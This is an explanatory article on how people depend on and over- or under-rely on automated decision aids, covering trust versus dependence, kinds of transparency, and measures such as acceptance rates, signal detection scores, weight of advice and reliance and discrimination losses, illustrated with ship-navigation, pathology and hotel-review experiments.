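# Dependence and overreliance on automated decision aids: how people use advice over repeated trials, and what showing the reasons changes

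## What it means to depend on a decision aid

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or action while a person makes the final decision. Examples include car navigation and systems that help ships' officers avoid collisions or doctors read medical images. No aid is right every time, so the person has to decide each time whether to follow its recommendation. *Dependence* means acting on the aid's advice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured it since at least the early 1990s, first with factory controllers and cockpit automation and more recently with machine-learning models.

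People can depend on an aid too much or too little, and both cause problems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later work still uses, gives an example of each. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation.

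### The four outcomes of advice

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied a laboratory version of the ship's officer's problem, in which the possible outcomes are easy to count. They gave 72 psychology students control of a simulated ship that another vessel was approaching. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, an aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The student then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre, and afterwards saw a score for safety, efficiency and obedience to the collision rules.

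Of the 40 scenarios, 32 called for a turn. Caskade recommended the better direction in 28 of them and the worse one in four. An aid's *reliability* is the share of cases in which its advice is correct. Caskade's reliability for turns was 87.5%. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it erred.

They followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones. For an average student, that works out at roughly these numbers:

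| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice (28 cases) | 20.2 | 7.8 (under-reliance) |
| Wrong advice (4 cases) | 2.7 (overreliance) | 1.3 (correct rejection) |

*Overreliance* means accepting advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is correct. Older papers often call them misuse and disuse, terms Parasuraman and Riley used in 1997 for relying too much on automation and neglecting it.

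The table shows that the students relied on the aid too little or too much, depending on whether their errors are counted as cases or as rates. On average, each student rejected nearly eight pieces of good advice and accepted fewer than three pieces of bad advice, so under-reliance led to more errors. But the students also accepted about two thirds of the aid's wrong recommendations, almost the same rate at which they accepted correct ones. This comparison is rough because each student saw only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues found a wider gap in a second experiment, in which 56 students saw eight wrong turn recommendations each. Those students accepted about 75% of the correct advice and 57% of the wrong advice.

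Overreliance is also judged by the outcome, which the person did not know at the time. A student who could not tell Caskade's good advice from its bad, and had no better judgement of their own, would have done best to accept everything. That student would have turned the better way in 28 of 32 cases, but would also have accepted all of the aid's errors.

Unlike the ship experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what people decided without the aid. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again, after a two-week break, with an AI model's estimate in view. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. The AI estimates made the experts more accurate overall,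 but in about 7% of the aided judgements, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Some of those answers might have changed even without the aid, but the study can't show how many because nobody made a second unaided estimate.

When the person's own first answer is also recorded, the four outcomes become eight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, tabulates all eight. The first answer matters because people can agree with an aid without depending on it. A pathologist who would have written 40% anyway has not been swayed by an AI estimate of 40%. When the answer is a number, people can also accept advice in part. The experts in the tissue study tended to settle between their own first estimate and the AI's, and gave the two nearly equal weight.

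### Trust is an attitude, dependence a behaviour

Research on automation distinguishes trusting advice from following it. Lee and See define *trust* as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by asking for a rating. The students in the ship experiment, for example, answered on a ten-point scale whether they had trusted the system to give accurate advice. Dependence shows in what people do, so an observer can record it without asking them.

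Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology to explain why people can trust an aid without using it. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, because a skilled operator can trust the aid but overrule it out of greater confidence in their own judgement.

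People can also depend on an aid they do not trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, suggests that a very hard task almost forces operators to rely on the aid, whatever they think of it, because they could not keep up without it. Some rely on it even when their unaided judgement would be better, which Wickens and Dixon earlier likened to clinging to a concrete life preserver.

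A new display may raise trust ratings without changing people's decisions, or the reverse. Yet many studies use acceptance of advice as a measure of trust, a practice Patton criticises. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that trust and dependence were only weakly correlated across people.

Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Many authors write "reliance" where others write "dependence". In research on alarms, "compliance" means acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" means carrying on while it is silent. Pharmer and colleagues use "compliance" more broadly, for following any recommendation.

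*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust or dependence and what the aid can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capability and distrust when trust falls short of it. A person can be well calibrated on average without being able to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a student in the ship experiment had learned that Caskade was right 87.5% of the time and had accepted 87.5% of its turn recommendations, picked at random. The student's dependence would match the aid's reliability exactly, but on average the student would still accept 3.5 of the four wrong recommendations and reject 3.5 of the correct ones.

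That student has no sense of which recommendations to doubt. Lee and See call part of this missing sense temporal specificity, meaning trust that follows the aid's capability from moment to moment. In recent work on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis express the same requirement in terms of behaviour, adopting a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

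### Three kinds of transparency

Designers have tried to give people that ability by showing them more about the aid. *Transparency* covers any information about how the aid works, how certain its advice is, or the reasons for that advice. Experiments on transparency have tested very different displays, so it helps to sort them by what the person sees.

Some displays show how reliable or confident the aid is. In the second ship experiment, half the students saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. The figure was 75 to 80% in easy scenarios, where Caskade made no errors, and 65 to 69% in hard ones, where 41% of its recommendations were wrong. The figures were correctly higher in the easy scenarios but greatly understated the difference in accuracy.

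How people depend on an aid also varies with which accuracy figure they are given. Luo, Du and Yang's *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust* reports an experiment in which 60 people watched for threats with an imperfect detector. Some learned how often the detector was right overall, or how often a given signal was correct. Others learned its hit rate, the share of real threats it caught, along with its rate of correct all-clears. People depended on the detector more appropriately when given the first kind of figure. That makes sense, because someone looking at an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true, which a hit rate does not show directly.

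Another kind of transparency is explaining how the aid works in general, usually before the task begins. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which people searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of a contrast detector. Participants lost trust in the detector after seeing it fail, unless the experimenters had explained that it responds to human-like shapes and that the shading from a tree can look like one. Such an explanation tells people what kind of mistake to expect, though it isn't about any particular case.

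The first ship experiment also used a general explanation. The collision rules favour turning right, to pass behind the other ship, and in an earlier version of the task students had followed only 48% of the recommendations to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues then built the rules into Caskade's calculation and told the students so, who followed 61% of correct left-turn advice. The explanation may well have helped, but the two figures come from separate experiments, and the algorithm changed along with the instructions.

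A *displayed rationale* gives the reasons for one particular recommendation. Luo and colleagues built one into a computer game in which a player hunts for gold on a grid that hides pits and a monster, and an assistant recommends the next square. Without the rationale, the player sees only a red star on the recommended square. With it, the player sees, for every available square, the chances of finding gold, a pit, the monster or nothing, and the expected score.

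Gold adds 500 points and a pit subtracts 100. If the assistant has ruled out both a pit and the monster on a square, it assigns even chances to gold and to nothing, for an expected score of 250. If it has ruled out only the monster, then gold, a pit and nothing each get a one-in-three chance, and the expected score drops to about 133. Unlike a bare confidence figure, a display with both rows lets the player see why the assistant ranks the first square higher and object if one of the chances looks wrong.

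Many experiments combine these kinds of information. A common scheme, which *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* summarises, ranks transparency as low when the display gives only basic information such as the plan, medium when it adds the reasoning, and high when it also adds an estimate of confidence. Each step adds a different kind of information, although the word "levels" suggests more of the same kind. An experiment built on this scheme therefore tests confidence estimates only together with reasons. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a test of the two separately, in a task where people choose between plans for uncrewed vehicles.

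### Why repeated use matters

People usually use a decision aid many times. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automated driving, describes a feedback loop in which the performance people see affects their trust in the automation, and their trust influences whether they rely on it. The students in the ship experiment made decisions with Caskade over 40 rounds. Nobody told them how reliable it was, so they had to work that out from the scores that followed their decisions.

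The order of events can therefore matter as much as the total. A student who met a wrong recommendation in the third scenario had seen little good advice by then, while one who met the same error in the thirty-fifth had seen a long run of mostly sound advice. An average over the session doesn't show this difference in order. Someone who accepts all the advice in the first half and half of it in the second has an acceptance rate of 75%. Someone who starts out wary, accepting half the advice, and then accepts all of it in the second half has the same rate, although the two would probably behave quite differently the next day.

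Most of the older evidence doesn't show how trust and reliance change over repeated trials. Luo and colleagues point out that participants in earlier transparency experiments usually worked through many trials, but the researchers measured trust once, at the end, and averaged behaviour and performance over the whole session. Luo and colleagues instead asked for a trust rating after every map in their own game. In 2026, Raees and Papangelis still describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored.

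This kind of learning also depends on finding out what happened. The student saw within seconds whether the simulated ship had passed at a safe distance, but a pathologist who signs off on a wrong estimate may learn of the error weeks later or never.

### Four views of what people do with advice

Researchers disagree about how people decide whether to accept a recommendation, and about what showing them the reasons changes. One view is that seeing the reasons helps people judge each recommendation, so they accept more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. Another is that reasons make advice more persuasive, so people accept more of it whether or not it is correct. A third is that checking a recommendation takes effort, and people do it only when they expect the result to be worth it. A fourth is that under-reliance is more common than overreliance, and that people would usually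 decide better if they overruled good aids less often.

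## How dependence is measured and what an acceptance rate leaves out

The simplest measure of dependence is the *acceptance rate*:

acceptance rate = recommendations followed ÷ recommendations given

A researcher can calculate the acceptance rate just from a record of what the aid advised and what the person then did. This doesn't require knowing which advice was right, so the measure also works for tasks with no agreed answer, such as much of the work people give to AI agents.

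But two people with the same acceptance rate can treat advice very differently. Suppose that persons A and B each receive 100 recommendations from an aid that is right in 80 cases:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84% |
| Person B | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 84% |

B rejects 14 of the aid's 20 errors, while A rejects only 8. B also rejects fewer correct recommendations and will make more correct decisions. Someone else could reach the 84% acceptance rate by accepting all 20 wrong recommendations and 64 correct ones.

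The acceptance rate is in fact an average of the two rates in the table, weighted by the aid's reliability:

acceptance rate = reliability × acceptance of right advice + (1 − reliability) × acceptance of wrong advice

The acceptance rate can therefore change even when the person's behaviour doesn't. If the aid were right in only 60 of 100 cases, and A and B kept treating right and wrong advice as before, A's acceptance rate would drop to 78% and B's to 70.5%. A researcher who saw only the acceptance rates might conclude that both had begun to distrust the aid, B more than A.

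### Right and wrong advice counted separately

Reporting the two rates separately solves this problem, but it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and having enough of them to estimate a rate, and a good aid makes few errors. In the first ship experiment, each student saw four wrong recommendations about turns, so a single decision changed that student's rate of accepting wrong advice by 25 percentage points. Even with 20 wrong recommendations, chance alone could easily have moved A's count from 12 to 10 or 14.

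Researchers can get more errors from an aid by choosing the cases it advises on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI model classified 86% of reviews correctly, but they picked each participant's 16 reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Each person therefore saw eight errors instead of two or three. This also made the aid no better than chance, although participants may not have noticed, since they got no feedback after the two practice reviews.

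Some studies use a combined score that counts every case in which a person either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. If an aid is right more often than wrong, a person can raise this score just by accepting more advice, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is no evidence that people had become better at telling them apart.

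### Acceptance as signal detection

Two rates are harder to compare than one. If person C accepts 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, C does better than A on the right advice and worse on the wrong advice. It isn't obvious whether C judges advice differently or is more willing to accept it.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the two possibilities. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice, counting the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm.

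The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the person an impression somewhere between very doubtful and very convincing. Right recommendations tend to seem more convincing than wrong ones, but some wrong ones seem more convincing than some right ones. In the simplest version, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The person sets a threshold on this scale and accepts every recommendation above it.

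Two numbers then describe the person's behaviour. The first, *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the person can tell right advice from wrong, and at zero the person accepts both equally often. The second, *c*, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative *c* means the threshold is low and the person is generally ready to accept advice, while a positive *c* means the person is generally reluctant.

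Both come from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, because half the area lies below the centre, and *z*(90%) is 1.28.

For A, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(60%) is 0.25, which gives a *d′* of 1.03 and a *c* of −0.77. For B, *z*(97.5%) is 1.96 and *z*(30%) is −0.52, which gives a *d′* of 2.48 and a *c* of −0.72. A and B are about equally ready to accept advice and differ almost entirely in how well they can judge it. Person C has a *d′* of 1.12 and a *c* of −1.08, so C can judge advice about as well as A but is more willing to take it.

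Whether a threshold is too high or too low depends on how well the person can judge. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses the threshold as a ratio, *β*. Applied to advice, *β* is how likely an impression exactly at the threshold is when the recommendation is right, divided by how likely it is when the recommendation is wrong. In the equal-width version, *β* equals *e* to the power *c* × *d′*, about 0.45 for A and 0.17 for B. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best *β* for an aid that is right 80 times in 100 is 20/80, or 0.25. Both people now accept 84%, but by that standard A should accept somewhat more advice and B somewhat less.

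An experimenter who looks only at the usual measures, accuracy and agreement, would miss such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a change in an aid's design can shift people's threshold for accepting evidence without showing up in either measure.

The method needs an answer key, and its results depend on the assumed shape of the curves. It also can't give a finite *d′* when someone accepts all or none of the wrong advice, because *z*(100%) and *z*(0%) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. With this correction, a person who accepts four wrong recommendations out of four gets a rate of 4.5/5, or 90%, and one who accepts 20 out of 20 gets 20.5/21, or about 98%.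 The corrected *d′* therefore depends partly on how many errors the experimenter included.

### Alarms and their silence

Earlier research on alarms also used signal detection, but there *d′* usually describes how well the alarm, or the operator working alone, can tell a hazard from normal conditions. An operator may be good at spotting hazards but poor at knowing when to doubt the alarm, so a *d′* for one ability can't be used as a measure of the other.

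An alarm also gives advice when it is silent, since silence implies that no action is needed. This is why alarm researchers, following Joachim Meyer, separate compliance from reliance, as the previous section noted. Each has its own rate:

compliance = alarms the operator responds to ÷ all alarms

reliance = silent periods in which the operator takes no action ÷ all silent periods

Suppose an alarm sounds in 20 periods out of 100. One operator responds to ten of the 20 alarms and never acts during silence. Another responds to all 20 but also acts during ten of the 80 silent periods. Both do what the alarm indicates in 90 periods out of 100. But the first operator has a compliance of 50% and a reliance of 100%, while the second has a compliance of 100% and a reliance of 87.5%. The remedies would differ too, because an operator who ignores alarms may have experienced too many false ones, while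 an operator who acts during silence may have learned that the alarm misses problems.

These measures need a record of the silent periods as well as the alarms. They don't show whether the alarm was right unless the researcher splits each rate again by correctness. An operator who takes no action during silence may be checking the instruments carefully or may not be looking at all, and researchers can only tell which from a separate record of checking, such as eye movements.

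### What a first answer adds

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that a single aided answer can't show whether a person depended on the aid or already agreed with it. The usual solution is to have people answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge.

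Suppose that A's task offers two options, and that A never changes an answer when the aid agrees with it. Many combinations of first answers could then have led A to accept 72 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones. A's first answers might already have matched 40 of the right recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones, or 70 of the right and 11 of the wrong. The table gives four measures for each of these two cases.

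| Measure | Formula | 40 right and 5 wrong matched | 70 right and 11 wrong matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers | 84 of 100 (84%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Switch fraction | switches to the aid's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 39 of 55 (71%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 32 of 40 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
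| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 8 of 15 (53%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for all four measures, and Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two relative ones. The agreement fraction is another name for the acceptance rate, so it is the same in both columns. The other measures show that A depends heavily on the aid in one case and hardly at all in the other.

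Schemmer and colleagues recommend reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, and their own results show why. In the group that saw advice without explanations, people kept about 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take this relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people switched to right advice in only about 30% of the cases where they had first been wrong, and to wrong advice in about 28% of the cases where they had first been right. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.04. People seem to have kept most of their answers whatever the aid advised, which would produce a high relative self-reliance without any skill at spotting errors. They were right about only 55.5% of the reviews on their own, so they had little to judge the advice by.

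Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting deepfake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and rejected incorrect advice in 80%. If each percentage is treated as a single rate, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* is about +0.63. Berger and colleagues conclude that people take too little advice and are poor at telling correct advice from incorrect.

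A's *c* of −0.77 does not show that A is unusually trusting compared with the people in the ten datasets, whose *c* was +0.63, because A's figure covers all 100 recommendations, including the many that matched A's own view. If A's first answers had matched 70 right and 11 wrong recommendations, A's *c* for the remaining disagreements would be about +1.03, meaning A was more reluctant to follow advice than those people were. A study that applies signal detection to advice needs to report which cases it counted.

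Another pair of measures compares harmful outcomes with helpful ones. As Casolin and colleagues describe, Cabitza and colleagues proposed an odds ratio for automation bias. It divides the odds that wrong advice overturns a right first answer by the odds that the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice, with both odds taken over all cases. In the left-hand version of A's history, A gave up seven right answers after wrong advice and kept eight, so the ratio is 0.87. In the right-hand version the counts are one and eight, and the ratio is 0.12. A matching ratio divides the odds that the person refuses a right correction by the odds that they accept one. It is 0.18 on the left and 4.3 on the right, where A refused eight right corrections and accepted two.

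Most of these measures leave out the cases where the aid agreed with the first answer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, they can't reveal dependence. But this can leave few cases to measure. In the right-hand column, only nine of the 100 cases count towards relative self-reliance, and a more skilled person would have even fewer for relative AI reliance. The excluded cases may also include real dependence, since someone unsure of a wrong answer might have looked further if the aid hadn't agreed.

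### Estimates that move part of the way

In the pathology experiment from the previous section, the 28 experts answered in percentages, so the researchers could measure both whether wrong advice overturned a right answer and how far each estimate moved. The experts made 560 aided estimates, and in 67 of them they switched from their own side of the 25% threshold to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues count 29 of those changes as corrections and 38 as new errors.

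Dividing 38 by 560 gives the reported 7% rate of automation bias, close to the 6 to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The rate depends heavily on the denominator, since the same 38 errors make up 57% of the 67 switches. Relative self-reliance would use as its denominator only the cases where the expert had been right working alone and the AI was wrong. There are fewer than 560 of those, so the rate of overreliance would be higher than 7%.

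A count of crossings at 25% also leaves out the size of the error. The experts made half their estimates against a ten-second countdown and half without it. Wrong advice overturned 19 right answers in each half, but in those cases the estimates missed the true value by an average of about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. There are too few cases to conclude much more. The count can also make an aid look worse than it is, because an expert who moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% has improved the estimate without crossing 25%. New errors outnumbered corrections, but the AI cut the mean error in untimed estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 points.

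For numerical answers, the usual measure of influence is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight on the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert didn't move, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's figure. The weight is negative if the expert moves away from the advice and above 1 if the expert overshoots it.

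The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. An expert who goes from 48% to 53% after seeing 50% gets a weight of 2.5. Researchers often set such values to 0 or 1, which can distort the average. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

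This version doesn't show whether the expert moved toward the advice or away from it. With a first estimate of 30% and advice of 50%, an expert who moves up to 35% and one who moves down to 25% both get a weight of 0.25.

The experts gave the AI an average normalised weight of 0.51, which was higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48). More experienced experts gave it less weight. For comparison, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving about 50% is ideal when the advice is independent and as good as their own judgement.

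The 0.51 may overstate the AI's influence, because the experts made their two estimates two weeks apart. An expert who ignored the AI and happened to write 25% the second time would still get a weight of 0.17. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the AI's. It gave the AI a weight of 0.44, which may also be too high. The experts and the AI assessed the same cells, so the experts' second estimates would probably have tracked the AI's to some extent even if they had never seen it.

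Neither version of the measure shows whether the advice was accurate. An expert who moves halfway towards the advised estimate gets the same weight whether that estimate is right or wrong.

### Relying at the wrong rate and in the wrong cases

The measures so far mostly grade people by outcomes they couldn't know when they decided. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this confuses following the aid too often or too seldom overall with following it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases.

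Their framework treats each decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the aid's. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the aid, the same quantity as the switch fraction when the person has to choose one answer or the other. Four scores then measure how well the person chose:

- The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the aid or always keeping one's own answer.
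- The *benchmark* is the best expected score for an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose case by case.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best expected score for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person did.
- The *behavioural score* is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

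reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − behavioural score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In an invented example, a person and an aid disagree in 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The images are clear in 60 cases, where the aid has an 80% chance of being right, and blurred in the other 40, where its chance is only 30%. Always following the aid would give 60 correct answers on average, and always keeping one's own answer would give 40, so the baseline is 60. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid only on the clear images, giving a benchmark of 76 correct answers. Case-by-case judgement can therefore add at most 16 correct answers to the baseline.

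Now suppose the real person follows the aid in 70 cases, 50 clear and 20 blurred, and gets 62 right on average. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the aid 70 times would choose all 60 clear images and ten blurred ones, and would get 72 right. The reliance loss is (76 − 72)/16, or 25%, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 62)/16, or 62.5%. Most of the loss therefore comes from following the aid on the wrong images. The person also over-relies, following the aid 70 times when 60 would have been best, but a warning to trust it less would do little to reduce the discrimination loss.

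Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which gave people multiple-choice questions from an American law-school admission test and help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no overall improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal. This excess lowered their performance very little, though, and most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

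The framework can also show that an experiment left little room for improvement. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, in which people judged hotel reviews with an AI that was far more accurate than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker could have gained almost nothing by combining human and AI judgments. Dividing by such a small gap also makes both losses large and unstable.

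In this framework, "over-reliance" means relying on the aid more than is ideal, which differs from its meaning in most other studies. A person can therefore accept many wrong recommendations without over-relying, as long as following the aid had the better expected outcome. The student in the previous section who accepted everything because they couldn't tell Caskade's good advice from its bad would not be over-relying in this sense.

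The benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. When each case is unique, as with written reviews, a researcher can't observe how often the aid is right in cases exactly like it. In their main analysis of the three experiments, Guo and colleagues used the recorded outcomes themselves, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight and probably inflates the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate of the benchmark, and reached the same conclusions. The framework also can't be applied to answers that fall between the person's and the aid's, as in the pathology experiment. And researchers can't tell from a discrimination loss whether people misjudged the aid or themselves.

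### What studies measure in practice

Many experiments still use simpler measures. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis counted how often each measure appeared:

| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
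| Accuracy when the first answer differed from the advice | 5 |

Only one experiment used the weight of advice, and *d′* and *c* aren't among the listed measures. Over-reliance gets more attention than under-reliance, and studies calculate both in different ways. Ten of the experiments count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, regardless of the person's initial answer. Ten others use the relative measures, which count only cases where the person was right before seeing the advice. The remaining two use the approach of Cabitza and colleagues.

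These counts probably make the field look more careful than it is. Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because those measures can't show whether reliance was appropriate. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, which makes the pathology study unusual.

Twenty of the experiments asked participants for a first answer before showing the advice, in at least part of the study. That step makes the relative measures possible, but it may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. A driver using car navigation doesn't normally write down a route before seeing the recommended one. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up, and has thought about the case more than someone who sees the advice at once.

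In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw a computer's risk prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the computer at closer to the ideal rate. But these people also had a slightly higher discrimination loss, meaning they were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to follow it.

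People's commitment to their first answers may therefore partly explain the low acceptance of correct advice in the datasets of Berger and colleagues. A long break between the two answers, as in the pathology experiment, should weaken that commitment, but it also allows answers to change for reasons unrelated to the aid. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving the same cases to a separate group without the aid. They then learn how much the advice changed decisions on average, but not which decisions it changed.

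## The view that seeing the reasons helps people judge when to accept advice

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school test data and found that people lost most of their score by following the AI on questions where they should not have. A long-standing view in human factors is that showing people the reasons for each recommendation would help them tell which ones to doubt.

Suppose a task has two options and an aid recommends the right one in 80 cases out of 100. As with Caskade, someone who knows only this record, and has no useful judgement of their own, does best to accept every recommendation, which gives 80 correct decisions. If seeing the aid's reasons leads the person to reject ten of the 20 wrong recommendations, but also five of the right ones, they make 85 correct decisions. In a two-option task, seeing the reasons is better than accepting everything whenever it leads people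 to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This becomes harder as the aid improves. An aid that is right 95 times in 100 leaves only five errors to catch, and 95 right recommendations that the person might reject by mistake.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, attribute part of the trouble with decision aids to operators usually knowing only how reliable the aid is overall, which makes it hard to decide case by case whether to follow it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, explain how seeing the reasons should help. People using an aid with a poor record should no longer reject good advice merely because earlier advice was bad. They should also catch more of the rare errors made by an aid with an excellent record,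 provided they still do at least a little checking.

### Lee and See on appropriate reliance

Much of the theory behind this view comes from Lee and See, who argue that trust guides people's use of automation when it is too complex to understand completely. They say designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do, which may mean lowering people's current trust.

Besides calibration and temporal specificity, trust should have *resolution*, meaning that large differences in the aid's capability produce large differences in trust. If an aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, a person whose trust rating drops only from 8 to 7 in fog has poor resolution. *Functional specificity* means trusting the parts of a system separately. A driver might trust a navigation system's maps but doubt its arrival times.

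To form this kind of trust, people need what Lee and See call performance, process and purpose information. For a car navigation system, performance is how often it has found a good route. Process is how it chooses one, perhaps from live traffic reports, and purpose is what its designers built it for, perhaps ordinary cars. A lorry driver who knows the system was built for cars can expect it to ignore vehicle height, while one who knows only its performance may not find out until it sends them to a low bridge. Someone who knows that the system depends on traffic reports can also doubt it on country roads, where there are few reports, without first being given bad routes there.

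Lee and See also expect trust to be steadier when it has several bases. People who trust an aid only for its performance can suddenly lose that trust when it performs worse, whereas people who understand how it works can attribute a failure to particular conditions. Lee and See cite Zuboff's 1988 study of operators adapting to new technology. The operators' trust came first from trial and error, then from understanding how the technology worked, and finally became something like faith.

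Lee and See offer some evidence against the worry that steadier trust will make people less watchful. In one condition of a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but they say this possibility needs more research.

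### Explaining why an aid might fail

The experiments with the camouflaged-soldier detector fit the idea that trust based on performance alone is fragile. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three of the experiments with students at Cameron University and reported them in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. The students considered the detector trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions, unless they knew why it might err.

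In Lee and See's terms, the explanation about human-like shapes and tree shading is information about process. With it, students could understand an error without concluding that the whole detector was bad, and in principle they could also see that slides with trees needed a second look.

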